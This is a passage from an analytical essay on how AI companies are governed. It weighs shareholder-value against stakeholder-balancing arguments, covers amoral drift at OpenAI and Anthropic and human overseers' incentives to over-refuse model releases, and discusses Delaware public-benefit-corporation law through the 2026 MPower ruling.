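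This is good evidence that the statement changed little, but whether it counts against balancing depends on what the law allowed. About 70% of the US signatories are Delaware companies, and Bebchuk and Tallarita read Delaware law much as the law firm Cooley does. On that reading, most signatories had no power to balance interests, so their inaction is weak evidence about how boards with that power would behave.

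Martin Lipton, whose law firm Wachtell Lipton advises company boards, reads the law differently. In *Professor Bebchuk’s Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020), a memorandum he wrote with four colleagues, he maintains that the law "fully authorizes stakeholder governance". If he is right, the Roundtable signatories could have balanced interests, and most chose not to put that in their guidelines, which makes the evidence more damaging to stakeholder governance.

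### What directors asked for when they sold the company

The sale of a company is a better test, because constituency statutes clearly allow directors to bargain for people other than shareholders. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021) studied sales of sizeable public companies in states with such statutes from 2000 to 2019. They chose sales to private equity firms, which have strong incentives to maximise returns and so may cut jobs. They collected by hand the negotiating history and all the terms of more than a hundred deals.

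Directors bargained hard for shareholders, who received substantially more than their shares' market price before the deal. Directors and executives also gained on their own shares. They often secured extra payments, and many obtained promises of continued employment.

Workers got almost no protection. In nearly all the deals, the buyer remained free to dismiss as many employees as it liked, and in the rare deals that restricted layoffs, employees had no right to enforce the limits. Directors also generally obtained no limits on buyers' choices that could hurt consumers, suppliers, creditors or the environment. A few buyers promised to keep the headquarters where it was or to continue some local giving, but the promises were vague and no beneficiary could enforce them.

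Mayer suggested that directors in this period were following shareholder-centred norms, which could change. Bebchuk and colleagues looked separately at the most recent deals, made when many executives were publicly praising stakeholder governance, and found that stakeholders got no more protection than before. They also argue that uncertainty about the statutes and the need for shareholders to approve a sale cannot explain most of the pattern.

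The statutes only permitted directors to consider other groups, though. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, blames the failure partly on this permissive wording and wants the law to say that directors "shall" balance interests, as Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations already do. Bebchuk and colleagues found that directors who had a duty to consider stakeholders made the same choices as directors who were only permitted to. But that comparison probably rests on few deals, since such duties were rare. Connecticut had one and replaced it with permission in 2010.

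The study is also limited to sales that went ahead, so a board that turned away a buyer to protect its workers would not appear in it. This matters for AI because the cautious choice is often not to do something, such as release a model. The study is strong evidence that directors seldom ask for protections as part of a profitable deal, but it does not measure how often they refuse such deals.

So the direct evidence shows more clearly that allowing boards to balance interests fails than that requiring them to do so fails. Bebchuk and Tallarita's case against a requirement relies more on their analysis of incentives. They apply this analysis to benefit corporations, where shareholders usually elect the whole board and courts let directors decide how to balance interests, and conclude that a social purpose in the charter is not enough by itself.

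### Less accountable to shareholders, and to nobody else instead

Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that letting boards balance interests does harm beyond failing to help workers, because it weakens shareholders' power over directors without giving anyone else such power.

Suppose one bidder for a company offers shareholders the highest price, while another offers less but would keep the chief executive. A board that owes a duty only to shareholders would struggle to justify the lower bid. A board that may also consider employees could say that the lower bidder would treat them better, whether or not that was its reason. The claim would sometimes be true, but only by coincidence, because nothing ties managers' comfort to employees' welfare.

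The history of constituency statutes somewhat supports this suspicion. Managers who wanted protection from hostile takeovers lobbied for them in the 1980s and 1990s. Lipton has cited the interests of employees and communities in arguing that boards should be able to reject takeovers, and has proposed that directors serve five-year terms. Bebchuk and Tallarita add that companies tend to perform worse when their managers have more protection from shareholders. However, they base this on Bebchuk's own survey of the research, and he has argued against such protection for years.

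This argument is in some tension with the one about incentives. If pay, elections and careers tie directors so closely to shareholders that they never help workers, a new doctrine seems unlikely to change that. Bebchuk and Tallarita answer that the tie is strong but incomplete. Directors already have some discretion, which they use for themselves, and the doctrine gives them more. The sales study fits this, since executives got jobs and payments while workers got nothing. But if they are right, the harm depends on what overseers want for themselves. A chief executive who wants to keep the job clearly gains from more discretion. A trustee with no shares and no career at stake has less to gain, perhaps only an easier life.

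In his memorandum, Lipton accuses Bebchuk of "cherry-picked data and recycled arguments" and of siding with activist hedge funds, which buy shares to press for changes that raise the price, but he doesn't identify any data that Bebchuk left out. He makes a serious point about legislation, quoting the journalist Martin Wolf's view that relying on regulation alone is hopeless while business lobbies against it.

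William Savitt, a co-author of the memorandum, wrote a longer reply, *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, with the legal scholar Aneil Kovvali. They report from their daily work that business leaders have had to focus too heavily on share prices and quarterly earnings, harming their companies and society. They concede that a broader model will not solve every problem but think companies need one to keep their legitimacy.

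Savitt and Kovvali agree with Bebchuk and Tallarita about the pressure on business leaders. The two sides disagree about whether permission to resist it would be enough, and the company sales suggest that it usually isn't. Savitt and Kovvali also call Bebchuk's prescription "doing nothing", which is unfair because he wants carbon taxes and stronger labour laws.

### Whether voluntary care delays regulation

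Bebchuk and Tallarita's last argument is that if people believe companies will protect the public voluntarily, they will press less hard for laws that force companies to do so. Campaigners might focus on persuading executives, donors might give to other causes, and officials would have an excuse to wait. Their example is climate change, where five large US environmental organisations have more than $500 million a year between them, which they could spend on lobbying either companies or governments.

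They don't measure how much money or effort has moved, so this remains a plausible prediction. But Lipton, who advises companies, does use the argument they fear in his memorandum. Wolf's passage ends with a call for new laws, but Lipton and his colleagues go on to say that such laws are "unnecessary if companies and investors embrace stakeholder capitalism".

Mayer objects that regulation has limits because companies lobby against anything that cuts their profits. Bebchuk and Tallarita find this an odd reason to trust the same companies to give up profits voluntarily. They accept that reform is hard but cite US limits on power-plant emissions and the creation of a consumer finance regulator as evidence that it is possible.

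Kovvali has since challenged what he calls the "stark choice hypothesis", the idea that pursuing stakeholders' interests inside companies gets in the way of government reform. Two scholars to whom he attributed this view defended themselves in *The Perils of Reforming Corporate Law to Favor Stakeholders* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). Pursuing stakeholders' interests inside companies can coexist with government reform. A company that funds its own safety research might support a law that holds its rivals to the same standard, or it might cite the research to argue that the law is unnecessary.

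### How a social purpose gives way to money

Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt that most boards ever intended to put others before shareholders. Founders of AI companies might reply that they did intend to, and wrote it into their charters. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explain how even a sincere purpose can fade, in a process they call amoral drift. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits*, they propose that companies follow their investors' wishes, including moral ones, perhaps by letting investors vote on policy.

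Drift begins when a bidder offers a premium for a "clean" company, planning to make it more profitable by making it "dirty". Suppose a shareholder would gain $1,000 by selling to the bidder but would pay $100,000 to prevent the resulting harm. If the decision were hers alone, she would refuse. But if there is only one chance in a thousand that her shares will settle the outcome, refusing is worth $100 to her, so she sells. Thousands of others reason the same way, and the company changes hands although most of its owners would have preferred it to stay clean. Directors who foresee this make the company dirty themselves, before a bidder can replace them. In Hart and Zingales's account, many also do so without any bidder, because they wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

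Founders can resist shareholder pressure by writing the purpose into the charter, issuing shares with unequal votes, or giving control to a board like a charitable foundation's. Each measure takes power away from ordinary shareholders, which is the loss of accountability that Bebchuk and Tallarita warn about.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that at AI companies such defences guard against the wrong people. When the chapter appeared in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were private and had no scattered shareholders to whom a bidder could appeal. The pressure came instead from what it calls "superstakeholders", indispensable employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits. Cash-poor start-ups create them by paying for scarce talent and computing power with shares. An engineer paid only a salary mostly wants the company to survive, but one who also holds shares gains from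 risky strategies that might make it far more valuable. In early 2024, OpenAI's employees could sell shares at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell, but engineers can leave together for a competitor, and a cloud provider can withhold the computers the company runs on. The chapter uses this difference to explain why OpenAI's board could not sustain its dismissal of Sam Altman, though it describes its account of the episode as partly speculative.

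Anthropic's stock-market listing has since given it outside shareholders, so the original form of drift may now apply to it too. The trust's power over board seats should make a hostile takeover harder, but it doesn't stop employees from watching the share price.

As a remedy, the chapter proposes paying staff in performance shares, whose number depends on results over about three years, and awarding more of them if the company meets its safety goals and avoids accidents. A board that had itself drifted away from safety could not credibly judge the company's record, so the chapter suggests an outside referee modelled on Anthropic's trust. Three years is also too short for dangers that might take a decade to appear, but few engineers would accept pay that arrived much later.

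The other remedy is to pay people in cash and raise money through special kinds of debt. With one kind, the company need not repay the lenders if it meets its social goals. A $1 billion bond like this would give directors a reason to delay a model that had failed a safety test, but not a strong enough one if the delay would cost $2.1 billion in sales, as in the earlier example. Another kind is low-interest debt that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission. If lenders would then own a tenth of the company, existing shareholders would gain from abandoning the mission only if that raised the company's value by more than about 11%, ignoring the cancelled debt. This might deter a small compromise, but it is unlikely to deter a race for a market that investors expect to be worth trillions. Few investors want to buy such debt anyway.

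The chapter concludes that citizens who believe AI poses serious threats "should not leave it to private ordering", meaning voluntary arrangements among companies and investors. Bebchuk and Tallarita reach the same conclusion about climate change. Until governments pass laws to address AI's threats, however, an AI company's board that rejected balancing in favour of shareholder value would have to judge every release by its benefit to shareholders.

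## The case for letting overseers balance

A board that judged every release by its benefit to shareholders would have a clear standard, but it would ignore any harm to other people that cost the company nothing. Defenders of balancing think this is worse than having a vague standard.

### What shareholders want besides money

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) agree with Milton Friedman that many companies should serve their shareholders, but deny that shareholders want only money. A company's sole owner could tell its directors to pollute less, and nobody would accuse them of neglecting their duty. Hart and Zingales see no reason for that duty to change when a company has thousands of owners.

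In their model, a company chooses between a clean policy and a dirty one that earns more but harms outsiders. Each shareholder gives that harm a weight, λ, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (counting a dollar of harm to strangers as heavily as a dollar of profit). A shareholder votes for the clean policy if

λ > (profit from dirty − profit from clean) / harm

In one of their examples, the clean policy earns $100 and the dirty one earns $150 but does $60 of damage, so only shareholders with a weight above 5/6 vote for clean. Now suppose that releasing the AI model that failed its safety test would earn $2 billion more than delaying it, but would do $5 billion of harm on average. Any shareholder with a weight above 0.4 would vote to delay. A board that had to maximise profit would release the model even if every shareholder had a weight of 0.9.

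If the expected harm were only $1 billion, no shareholder would vote to delay, and delay would cost more than it saved. The vote therefore depends on an estimate of harm, which shareholders would probably have to get from the company or an outside tester.

On this account, profit alone is the right goal if shareholders don't care about the harm a company does, if the law already makes the company pay for all of it, or if the harm is separable from the business, meaning that shareholders can put it right as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. Friedman's favourite case, corporate charity, is separable because shareholders can give away their own dividends. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) gives the contrasting case of the chemical company DuPont, whose shareholders could not clean up its plastic waste without great expense.

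A dangerous AI model looks more like the plastic than the charity, since nobody can use dividends to undo a cyberattack. The law is also unlikely to make a company pay in full for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. It is less certain that shareholders care enough. In 2021, 81% of DuPont's shareholders backed a proposal on plastic pollution, but the proposal asked the company to assess and disclose its pollution, which costs far less than giving up a profitable product. Shareholders with broad portfolios may also have a selfish reason for caution, because an AI-enabled attack could damage other companies they own.

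These arguments count against a mandate for profit alone, but they support giving directors less freedom than a balancing mandate would. Hart and Zingales concede that because ethical goals are hard to quantify, directors might use them to pass off self-interest as principle. They doubt that anyone could successfully sue a board for straying from a mission statement, so they wonder whether benefit corporations will work. They would rather let shareholders vote on the broad outlines of policy, perhaps on any proposal backed by holders of 5% of the shares.

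Such a vote could supply the weights that Michael Jensen found missing from stakeholder theory. If shareholders decided that a dollar of harm to the public should count as 50 cents of lost profit, the board in the example would have to delay, because $5 billion of harm would count as a $2.5 billion loss, more than the $2 billion gain. Directors would still estimate the harm, since that takes expertise. The weight is a matter of preference, so shareholders would set it, though people who owned no shares would have no say in either the weight or the estimate.

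### A referee for people who depend on one another

Boards also have to balance interests inside the company. *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (Blair and Stout, 1999) starts from the fact that people who build a business together often make investments they cannot take elsewhere. An engineer spends years learning one company's systems, and an investor's cash buys specialised equipment. Because they produce the result jointly, nobody can tell how much each contributed. If they fix their shares of the gains in advance, each has a reason to slack, but if they wait, they may waste the gains fighting over them.

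Giving one contributor control of a company can discourage the others from investing in it. Suppose an engineer and an investor each put in 3 units that they can't withdraw, and together produce 10, a surplus of 4. An investor who controlled the company could wait until the work was done and then pay the engineer only what another employer would offer. The engineer would foresee losing the 3 units and so would not put them in.

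Blair and Stout borrow a solution from the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, in which both sides hand control to an outsider who has invested nothing. In a public company, that outsider is the board of directors. It can divide the gains, dismiss people and settle disputes that managers could not. Even if a careless board wasted half the surplus, the engineer and the investor would each be one unit better off, because without a trusted outsider they would produce nothing. The board rarely has to rule on disputes, because the risk of an ill-informed ruling encourages people to settle them among themselves.

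On this theory, a board needs discretion because any group that could command the board would use it against the others. Delaware's courts have sometimes allowed boards wide discretion. *Director Accountability and the Mediating Role of the Corporate Board* (Blair and Stout, 2001) describes how the board of Time, the media company, turned down $200 a share in cash from Paramount in favour of a merger that gave shareholders securities trading at $125. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision, reasoning that directors may decide what is best in the long term. Since almost any decision might pay off eventually, directors who cite the long term can favour groups other than shareholders without admitting it.

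The theory has trouble explaining who would remove a bad referee. Blair and Stout do not want shareholders or anyone else to control the board directly, and they call shareholder voting in most public companies "a meaningless rite". They make an exception for takeover bids, when a rich and determined buyer can persuade shareholders to replace the board. They offer three reasons to expect directors with so much power to be benevolent. Directors who want to keep their positions must give every important group enough to stop it leaving. The law forbids directors to enrich themselves at the company's expense. Blair and Stout also believe that most directors respond to a culture that expects them to be trustworthy.

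The 2001 article relies heavily on trustworthiness, citing research in which people behave well without any threat of punishment. That research may be a good reason to expect decent conduct from directors, but trustworthiness isn't accountability in Bovens's sense, because no forum can question or sanction a director who turns out to be untrustworthy.

The threat of leaving protects engineers, who can withdraw their labour, and lenders, who can withhold credit, but not the public, which has nothing invested in an AI company to withdraw. Overseers who kept everyone who contributes to the company happy could therefore do so at the public's expense. Those contributors may also force the overseers out. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that most of the OpenAI directors who had dismissed Sam Altman lost their seats after employees revolted.

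A large enough majority of Anthropic's investors can remove the trustees who choose directors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call this power a "kill switch". When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that the required majority would grow along with the trust's power. The power to remove trustees guards against those who ruin the company, but investors have as little reason to remove lax trustees as to sue them.

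The company sales that Bebchuk and colleagues studied also pose a problem for the theory, because workers got almost no protection in them. Blair and Stout could reply that a sale to a single owner is an endgame, in which the public company and its team are about to dissolve. But employees who expect the board to abandon them in a sale have less reason to make the investments that the board is supposed to protect.

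Bratton (2021), in *Team Production Revisited*, still judges the theory favourably, largely because it explains why productive companies need some independence from markets. For AI, the theory makes a reasonable case for not letting investors run everything, but it does not show that a board will look after people outside the company.

### The cost of refusing too much

Replacing profit with safety as the single goal creates a different problem, because the harm from a wrong refusal is harder to see than the harm from a wrong approval. If an overseer approves a model and someone uses it to shut down a hospital, reporters will find the victims and a legislature will ask who allowed it. If the overseer refuses a model that would have helped doctors detect cancer earlier, the patients it would have helped will probably never know. Critics have long made this complaint about drug approval, and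 some make it about nuclear regulation.

Suppose each model would bring the public $100 million in benefits, and an accident would do $1 billion of harm. Releasing a model is worthwhile on average if the chance of an accident is below 10%. But suppose the public blames the overseer for all the harm and gives it credit for only a tenth of the benefits.

| Chance of an accident | Public's average gain from release | Overseer's average credit minus blame | Overseer's decision |
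|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $95 million | $5 million | Release |
| 5% | $50 million | −$40 million | Refuse |
| 20% | −$100 million | −$190 million | Refuse |

The overseer gets the 5% case wrong. Refusing twenty such models would prevent one accident on average and save $1 billion, but the public would lose $2 billion in benefits. If the overseer got no credit for benefits at all, it would refuse every model that carried any risk.

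The same imbalance leads to too much testing. Suppose a model starts with a 4% chance of an accident, each month of tests halves that chance, and each month of delay costs the public $15 million. The first month of tests is worth the delay because it reduces average harm from $40 million to $20 million. The second would reduce it by only $10 million, less than the delay costs, so the overseer should stop after one. An overseer who feels only a tenth of the cost of delay will test for four months.

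Adding benefits to the mandate gives the overseer a reason to count them and a legislature a reason to ask about them, but there are other remedies. In the example, a threshold mandate that allowed any model with less than a 10% chance of an accident would produce the right decisions without the overseer having to balance anything. A single goal can also avoid the problem if it is broad enough. Under OpenAI's rule for safety questions, for example, directors must serve humanity, so they can count the patients whom a delay would hurt.

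Overseers who are too strict about ordinary accidents can be too lenient about catastrophes, because there is a limit to how much anyone can punish them. Suppose a model has the same $100 million in benefits and a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The average harm is $1 billion, ten times the benefits, so the overseer should refuse the model. But if the worst possible blame feels to the overseer like a loss of $1 billion, the average blame is only $1 million, against $10 million of credit for the benefits, so the overseer would approve it.

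Over-caution is also more likely at a regulator than on a company's board. Directors see the sales the company loses when they refuse a release, and investors see them too and can complain. A safety committee with no responsibility for revenue falls in between.

### Whether commercial success serves safety

AI companies also argue that commercial success helps safety, which would make much of the balancing unnecessary. Anthropic says that commercial success pays for safety research, a claim that rests on the view that useful research requires building the most advanced models. The company also hopes to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer, and thinks it can do so only if it is a viable competitor. Its outside lawyers wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales.

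Much of this is plausible. Researchers need access to the most advanced models to study faults that appear only in them, and rivals are more likely to copy a company that is winning customers. If a cautious company drops out, its market remains. Hart and Zingales describe this dilemma for two competing companies. If one stays clean, a dirty rival with lower costs may take its customers and do more damage. They ask whether it is acceptable to do bad things that others would do anyway, and leave the question open.

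Suppose that releasing a model now would cause $60 million of harm on average, while waiting would let a more careless rival release one that causes $80 million. Someone who judged only by results would favour release. But if the rival would also have waited, release causes $60 million of harm that waiting would have avoided. The company's board has to guess what the rival will do, and it has a financial reason to assume the rival will release. The rival's directors can reason in the same way, so both companies may release early, each blaming the other.

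The argument also tends to assume that safety and profit don't conflict in the cases where oversight matters most. When a finished model has failed a safety test, directors who believe that sales support safety can count the $2.1 billion cost of delay twice, as a loss to investors and as a loss to safety research, while counting the failed test only once. Unless somebody estimates how much influence the company would lose by delaying and how much danger the delay would remove, the directors can describe almost any profitable release as a contribution to safety.

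In that example, the lost sales come to about 3% of a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. A leading company seems unlikely to lose its influence because of a loss that size. A delay that let a rival capture the market for good would be more serious. The argument is a good reason to keep a careful company in business and near the front, but it seldom justifies a particular release.

Anthropic makes the claim only for most day-to-day decisions, and says it needs an unusual structure because of "the potential for extreme events". Its example is a trust that ensures the company's leaders have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, rather than put first place in the market above everything else. So by the company's own account, its commercial interests do not reliably lead to safe decisions when the stakes are highest.

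### Finding someone to review the balance

An outside reviewer could make profit and safety support each other. *Principles versus principal* (Sinclair‐Desgagné, 2020) models a chief executive who divides hidden effort between revenue and the environment. Shareholders pay the executive for revenue. A second principal, who cares about the environment, checks the environmental results only if revenue passes a set level, then rewards or penalises the executive. The terms are generous enough that the executive wants to be checked, but the executive benefits from a check only if the environmental work is good. Working harder on revenue therefore gives the executive a reason to work harder on the environment too.

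An AI company could have a safety reviewer step in once a model's sales passed a certain figure, with the power to award bonuses or take back pay. This arrangement would make commercial success serve safety. The reviewer would still need a usable measure of safety, which may not exist according to Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and would never examine a dangerous model that sold badly.

Supporters of balancing as a form of accountability have to show that someone can review how an overseer balanced, even if nobody prescribed the weights. A written record, made before each decision, of the expected harm, the cost of avoiding it and the weight the board gave to each would help a reviewer considerably. For example, directors who gave up $1 billion of profit in March to prevent $2 billion of expected harm to the public would struggle to justify refusing in June to give up $1 billion to prevent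 $5 billion of harm.

Hart and Zingales would give much of the power to balance safety against profit to shareholders, who may not share the public's priorities. Blair and Stout would leave the balancing to the board and keep most disputes out of court, because any group that could easily sue directors might use the threat to extract favours. If judges stay out, defenders of balancing need another reviewer who has access to the safety tests and a reason to act for people who own no shares.

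## What courts can enforce when a board must balance

Judges are obvious candidates to review how a board has balanced profit against safety, since they can make a company hand over records and have no stake in its sales. Delaware first let companies become public benefit corporations (PBCs) in 2013, but no judge there explained in writing what PBC directors owe shareholders when control of the company changes hands until 2026. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook did so in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, a dispute over a student-loan company. The decision matters to many other companies, because the law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that have listed their shares or plan to.

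### The statute, provision by provision

Google's 2004 IPO prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", which, as Ortutay notes, was not legally binding. The Delaware Code, by contrast, requires a public benefit corporation's charter to name at least one specific public benefit, meaning a positive effect on people or interests other than its shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". It would be hard to prove that directors had failed to promote something so broad. Cooley warns boards that a vague purpose also makes it harder for them to show whose interests they considered.

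Section 365(a) requires the board to "manage or direct" the company in a way that balances shareholders' returns, the public benefit and the interests of anyone whom the company's conduct "materially" affects. The section doesn't define balancing, so a board that gave safety a hundredth of the weight it gave profit could argue that it had complied.

Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects them. The subsection's safe harbour protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no sensible person would approve it.

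Section 365(c) limits directors' liability when the safe harbour does not protect them. Delaware companies can adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365(c), failing to balance counts as neither for this purpose, unless there was a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise. Directors covered by such a clause would therefore probably pay no damages even if they forgot about the public altogether.

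Section 366 requires the company to give shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives, facts on the company's progress, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. Unless its charter or bylaws require it, the company need not publish the statement or use an outside standard, so the board can assess the company's performance by its own standards.

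Under Section 367, only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company's shares, alone or together, can sue over the balance. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. Open Casebook, a legal teaching text, notes that conventional Delaware companies have no such minimum for derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf.

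Listing has greatly lowered this threshold at Anthropic. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), so 2% would be worth $30 billion. Now that the shares trade on Nasdaq (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), about 24,100 of them, worth about $2 million at the offer price, would be enough. A pension fund or a rich campaigner could easily hold that many. But under Delaware's general rules for derivative suits, the campaigner would need to have owned shares when the board made the decision being challenged, and any damages would normally go to the company.

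A victim of an AI-enabled cyberattack might be able to sue the company under ordinary injury law, but could not sue its directors for balancing badly. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024 that he knew of no way for the public to enforce the company's mission in court. He described the PBC form as giving the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". The word "shall" in section 365(a) creates a mandate on paper, so Israel was presumably describing how the form works in practice.

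Shareholders can also remove the duty to balance. Variant's *AI Governance*, an investment firm's blog post, notes that a simple majority can drop a company's PBC status. Delaware required a larger majority until 2020. At Anthropic, an entity owned by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so other shareholders could not drop PBC status without its support.

### The ordinary duty in a sale of control

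Judges usually defer to the directors of a conventional Delaware company under the business judgment rule, which protects those who had no conflict of interest, acted in good faith and were not grossly negligent.

Courts review sales of control more strictly because directors and managers may have their own jobs and payouts in mind. In a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon, Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available to shareholders. Under a test called enhanced scrutiny, judges ask whether the directors had a reasonable aim and pursued it in a reasonable way. They uphold a reasonable decision even if they would have made a different one.

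Judges can use price to evaluate a board's decision to sell a company, but most board decisions have no such standard. Suppose one bidder offers $50 a share for an AI company, while another offers $45 and promises to keep the company's safety team. Directors of a conventional company have to take the $50, unless they doubt that the bidder can pay or complete the deal.

### How MPower's lenders took control

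MPower Financing, a PBC, lends to international students in the United States. It had issued more than $600 million in loans and by late 2024 seemed to be nearing profitability. But its agreements with lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it had failed to raise money by selling shares.

On 20 January two of MPower's lenders, the investment firms Tilden Park and King Street, offered $15 million. They already held nearly $109 million of the company's debt and about a quarter of its shares. On 30 January, a day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and added a right to convert their debt into shares. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 at MPower's last fundraising, in 2021. Conversion would raise the lenders' stake to almost 85% and cut the other shareholders' combined stake from 74.5% to 15%, so one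 who owned 1% of the company would be left with about 0.2%.

The board approved the outline but kept the right to seek other financing. The two directors chosen by Tilden Park did not vote. A committee of three independent directors then took over, hired its own lawyers and told a financial adviser, Gordian, to look for a deal that would dilute shareholders less. Other financiers had nine days to study MPower's records and make an offer. Gordian turned away a group of existing shareholders who offered to raise $20 million.

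The chief executive and a lawyer for the company both recommended a shareholder vote, and holders of more than half the shares wrote to the board asking for one. The committee approved the deal on 28 March without a shareholder vote. The lenders provided about $28 million and gained the right to appoint seven directors, a majority of the board. They could also veto new shares, mergers and the hiring or firing of managers.

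Holders of nearly 30% of the shares sued the committee for breach of duty and the lenders for aiding the breach. They mainly complained that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal. Cook dismissed the case without a trial. At that stage a judge has to accept the facts the plaintiffs allege, so the court never tested this account or established what the committee had discussed.

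### Why the shareholders lost

The two sides did not seem to dispute that the Revlon rule would have applied if MPower had been a conventional company. Cook distinguished the duty that rule imposes from the test judges apply. Directors cannot have a duty to put price first when the statute orders them to balance price against other interests. But the temptations in a sale of control are the same at a PBC, so judges might still apply a stricter test. Under this test, which Cook called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, a judge might ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. He did not decide whether the test applies, because the safe harbour resolved the case, but he said the committee would almost certainly have passed it.

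The shareholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested. Cook read the requirement that some sensible person would approve the decision as a ban on waste, a deal in which the company gets essentially nothing for what it gives up. But MPower had received cash it badly needed.

The remaining question was whether the committee was informed. The shareholders admitted that they had no facts to show gross negligence. Cook reasoned that even under the stricter test, they would have to allege that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the three interests they had to balance, and the complaint dealt only with price. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, the words "public benefit" appeared in the complaint once, to describe what type of company MPower was.

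In a later brief, the shareholders argued that the committee had not balanced anything, since nothing in the record showed that it had. Cook rejected this argument as late and unsupported, and noted that the shareholders could have demanded the company's records before suing. The record did not show that the committee had balanced, but Cooley stresses that MPower won because the shareholders never properly alleged a failure to balance.

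The claim against the lenders failed too. As Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) explains, the safe harbour deems directors to have satisfied their duties, so nobody else can have aided a breach. Delaware's other protections mostly limit the remedies against directors, so people who helped them breach their duties may still be liable. At an AI company, the PBC safe harbour could protect a cloud provider that had pressed the board into a bad deal.

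Morrison Foerster probably goes too far in inferring from Cook's reasoning that a director might have a defence after considering any one of the three interests. That reading would protect directors who studied the sales forecasts but never opened the results of a failed safety test. Cook also cites the general rule that directors must inform themselves of all material information reasonably available to them, and a failed safety test is plainly material to a decision to release the model. Morrison Foerster itself advises boards to consider and document all three interests.

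### Who lost a claim and who gained one

| Complaint | Conventional Delaware company | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Directors sold control too cheaply | Shareholders can sue for breach of the duty to seek the best price | Directors have no such duty, and shareholders must get past the safe harbour |
| Directors ignored the public benefit | No claim | Shareholders above the minimum holding can sue, but must get past the safe harbour |
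| Directors' decision harmed outsiders | Outsiders have no claim for breach of directors' duties | The same |

On paper, shareholders gave up a legal claim over price in return for one over how the board balances interests. Most of them have little reason to bring the new claim except to get a better price, which is roughly what MPower's shareholders tried to do after their first argument ran into difficulty.

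The students whom MPower exists to serve took no part in the case and could not have brought one. A rescue on better terms would presumably have kept the loans coming just as well, so the dispute hardly affected the company's mission. The duty to balance still helped defeat the shareholders. This fits Bebchuk and Tallarita's prediction that such duties would make directors less accountable to shareholders without making them accountable to anyone else. Fried and Reiter call the guardians of a company's mission "agents without principals." PBC directors usually do have principals, since shareholders elect them, but the students had no vote.

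The critics' case is weaker if the shareholders would have lost even at a conventional company, and they might well have. In 2025 Delaware changed its general company law to protect certain deals that disinterested directors approve in good faith and without gross negligence. Cook wrote that he would almost certainly have dismissed the claim against the committee on that ground too, and under a clause in MPower's charter that limits directors' liability. Delaware's Supreme Court has upheld the 2025 law, according to WHYY's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds controversial overhaul of state corporate law*. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) concludes that the law may now protect sales of control at conventional companies as well. If so, PBC status took less protection from MPower's shareholders than it first appears from the ruling, except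 perhaps in their claim against the lenders.

Defenders of balancing think the court enforced what it could. Wachtell Lipton (2026) concludes that PBC directors "can and must balance", but the form is "not a free pass". The committee still had to be informed and disinterested, and the company had to get something of value. The safe harbour would not have protected committee members if they had owned a stake in the lenders or approved the deal without looking at it.

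The ruling also supports PBC directors' freedom to sacrifice some shareholder value for a mission, which directors of conventional companies lack. Craigslist's founders once tried to stop eBay, a minority shareholder, from making the site more commercial by using a poison pill, which dilutes the stake of any shareholder who buys more than a set amount. As Variant recounts, the Court of Chancery struck it down in 2010, holding that directors of a for-profit company cannot protect a "culture" at shareholders' expense. PBC directors would have a much better argument, and in the example of the two bids they could accept $45 a share to keep the safety team. Morrison Foerster reports that some lawyers call PBC status a "sweet pill" because it lets a board turn down a higher bidder who would abandon the mission.

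This is a gain for AI safety because a board that wants to turn down profit from harm no longer has to pretend that refusing will make shareholders richer. But the directors could also take the $50 and lose the safety team, and the safe harbour would protect that choice equally. Gadinis (2026) writes in slides for a lecture on AI and company law that legal form "widens the freedom to choose" but never guarantees the choice.

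The board's decision may at least leave more evidence. Reed Smith and other law firms now urge PBC boards to record how they weighed all three interests, and Cooley expects shareholders to demand those records before they sue. These firms advise companies, so their aim is to protect boards. The records could still help an outside reviewer, but only if they contain the directors' actual estimates. Some lawyers would accept minutes that record only that the board "considered safety," but a reviewer could learn almost nothing from them.

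### What no court has decided

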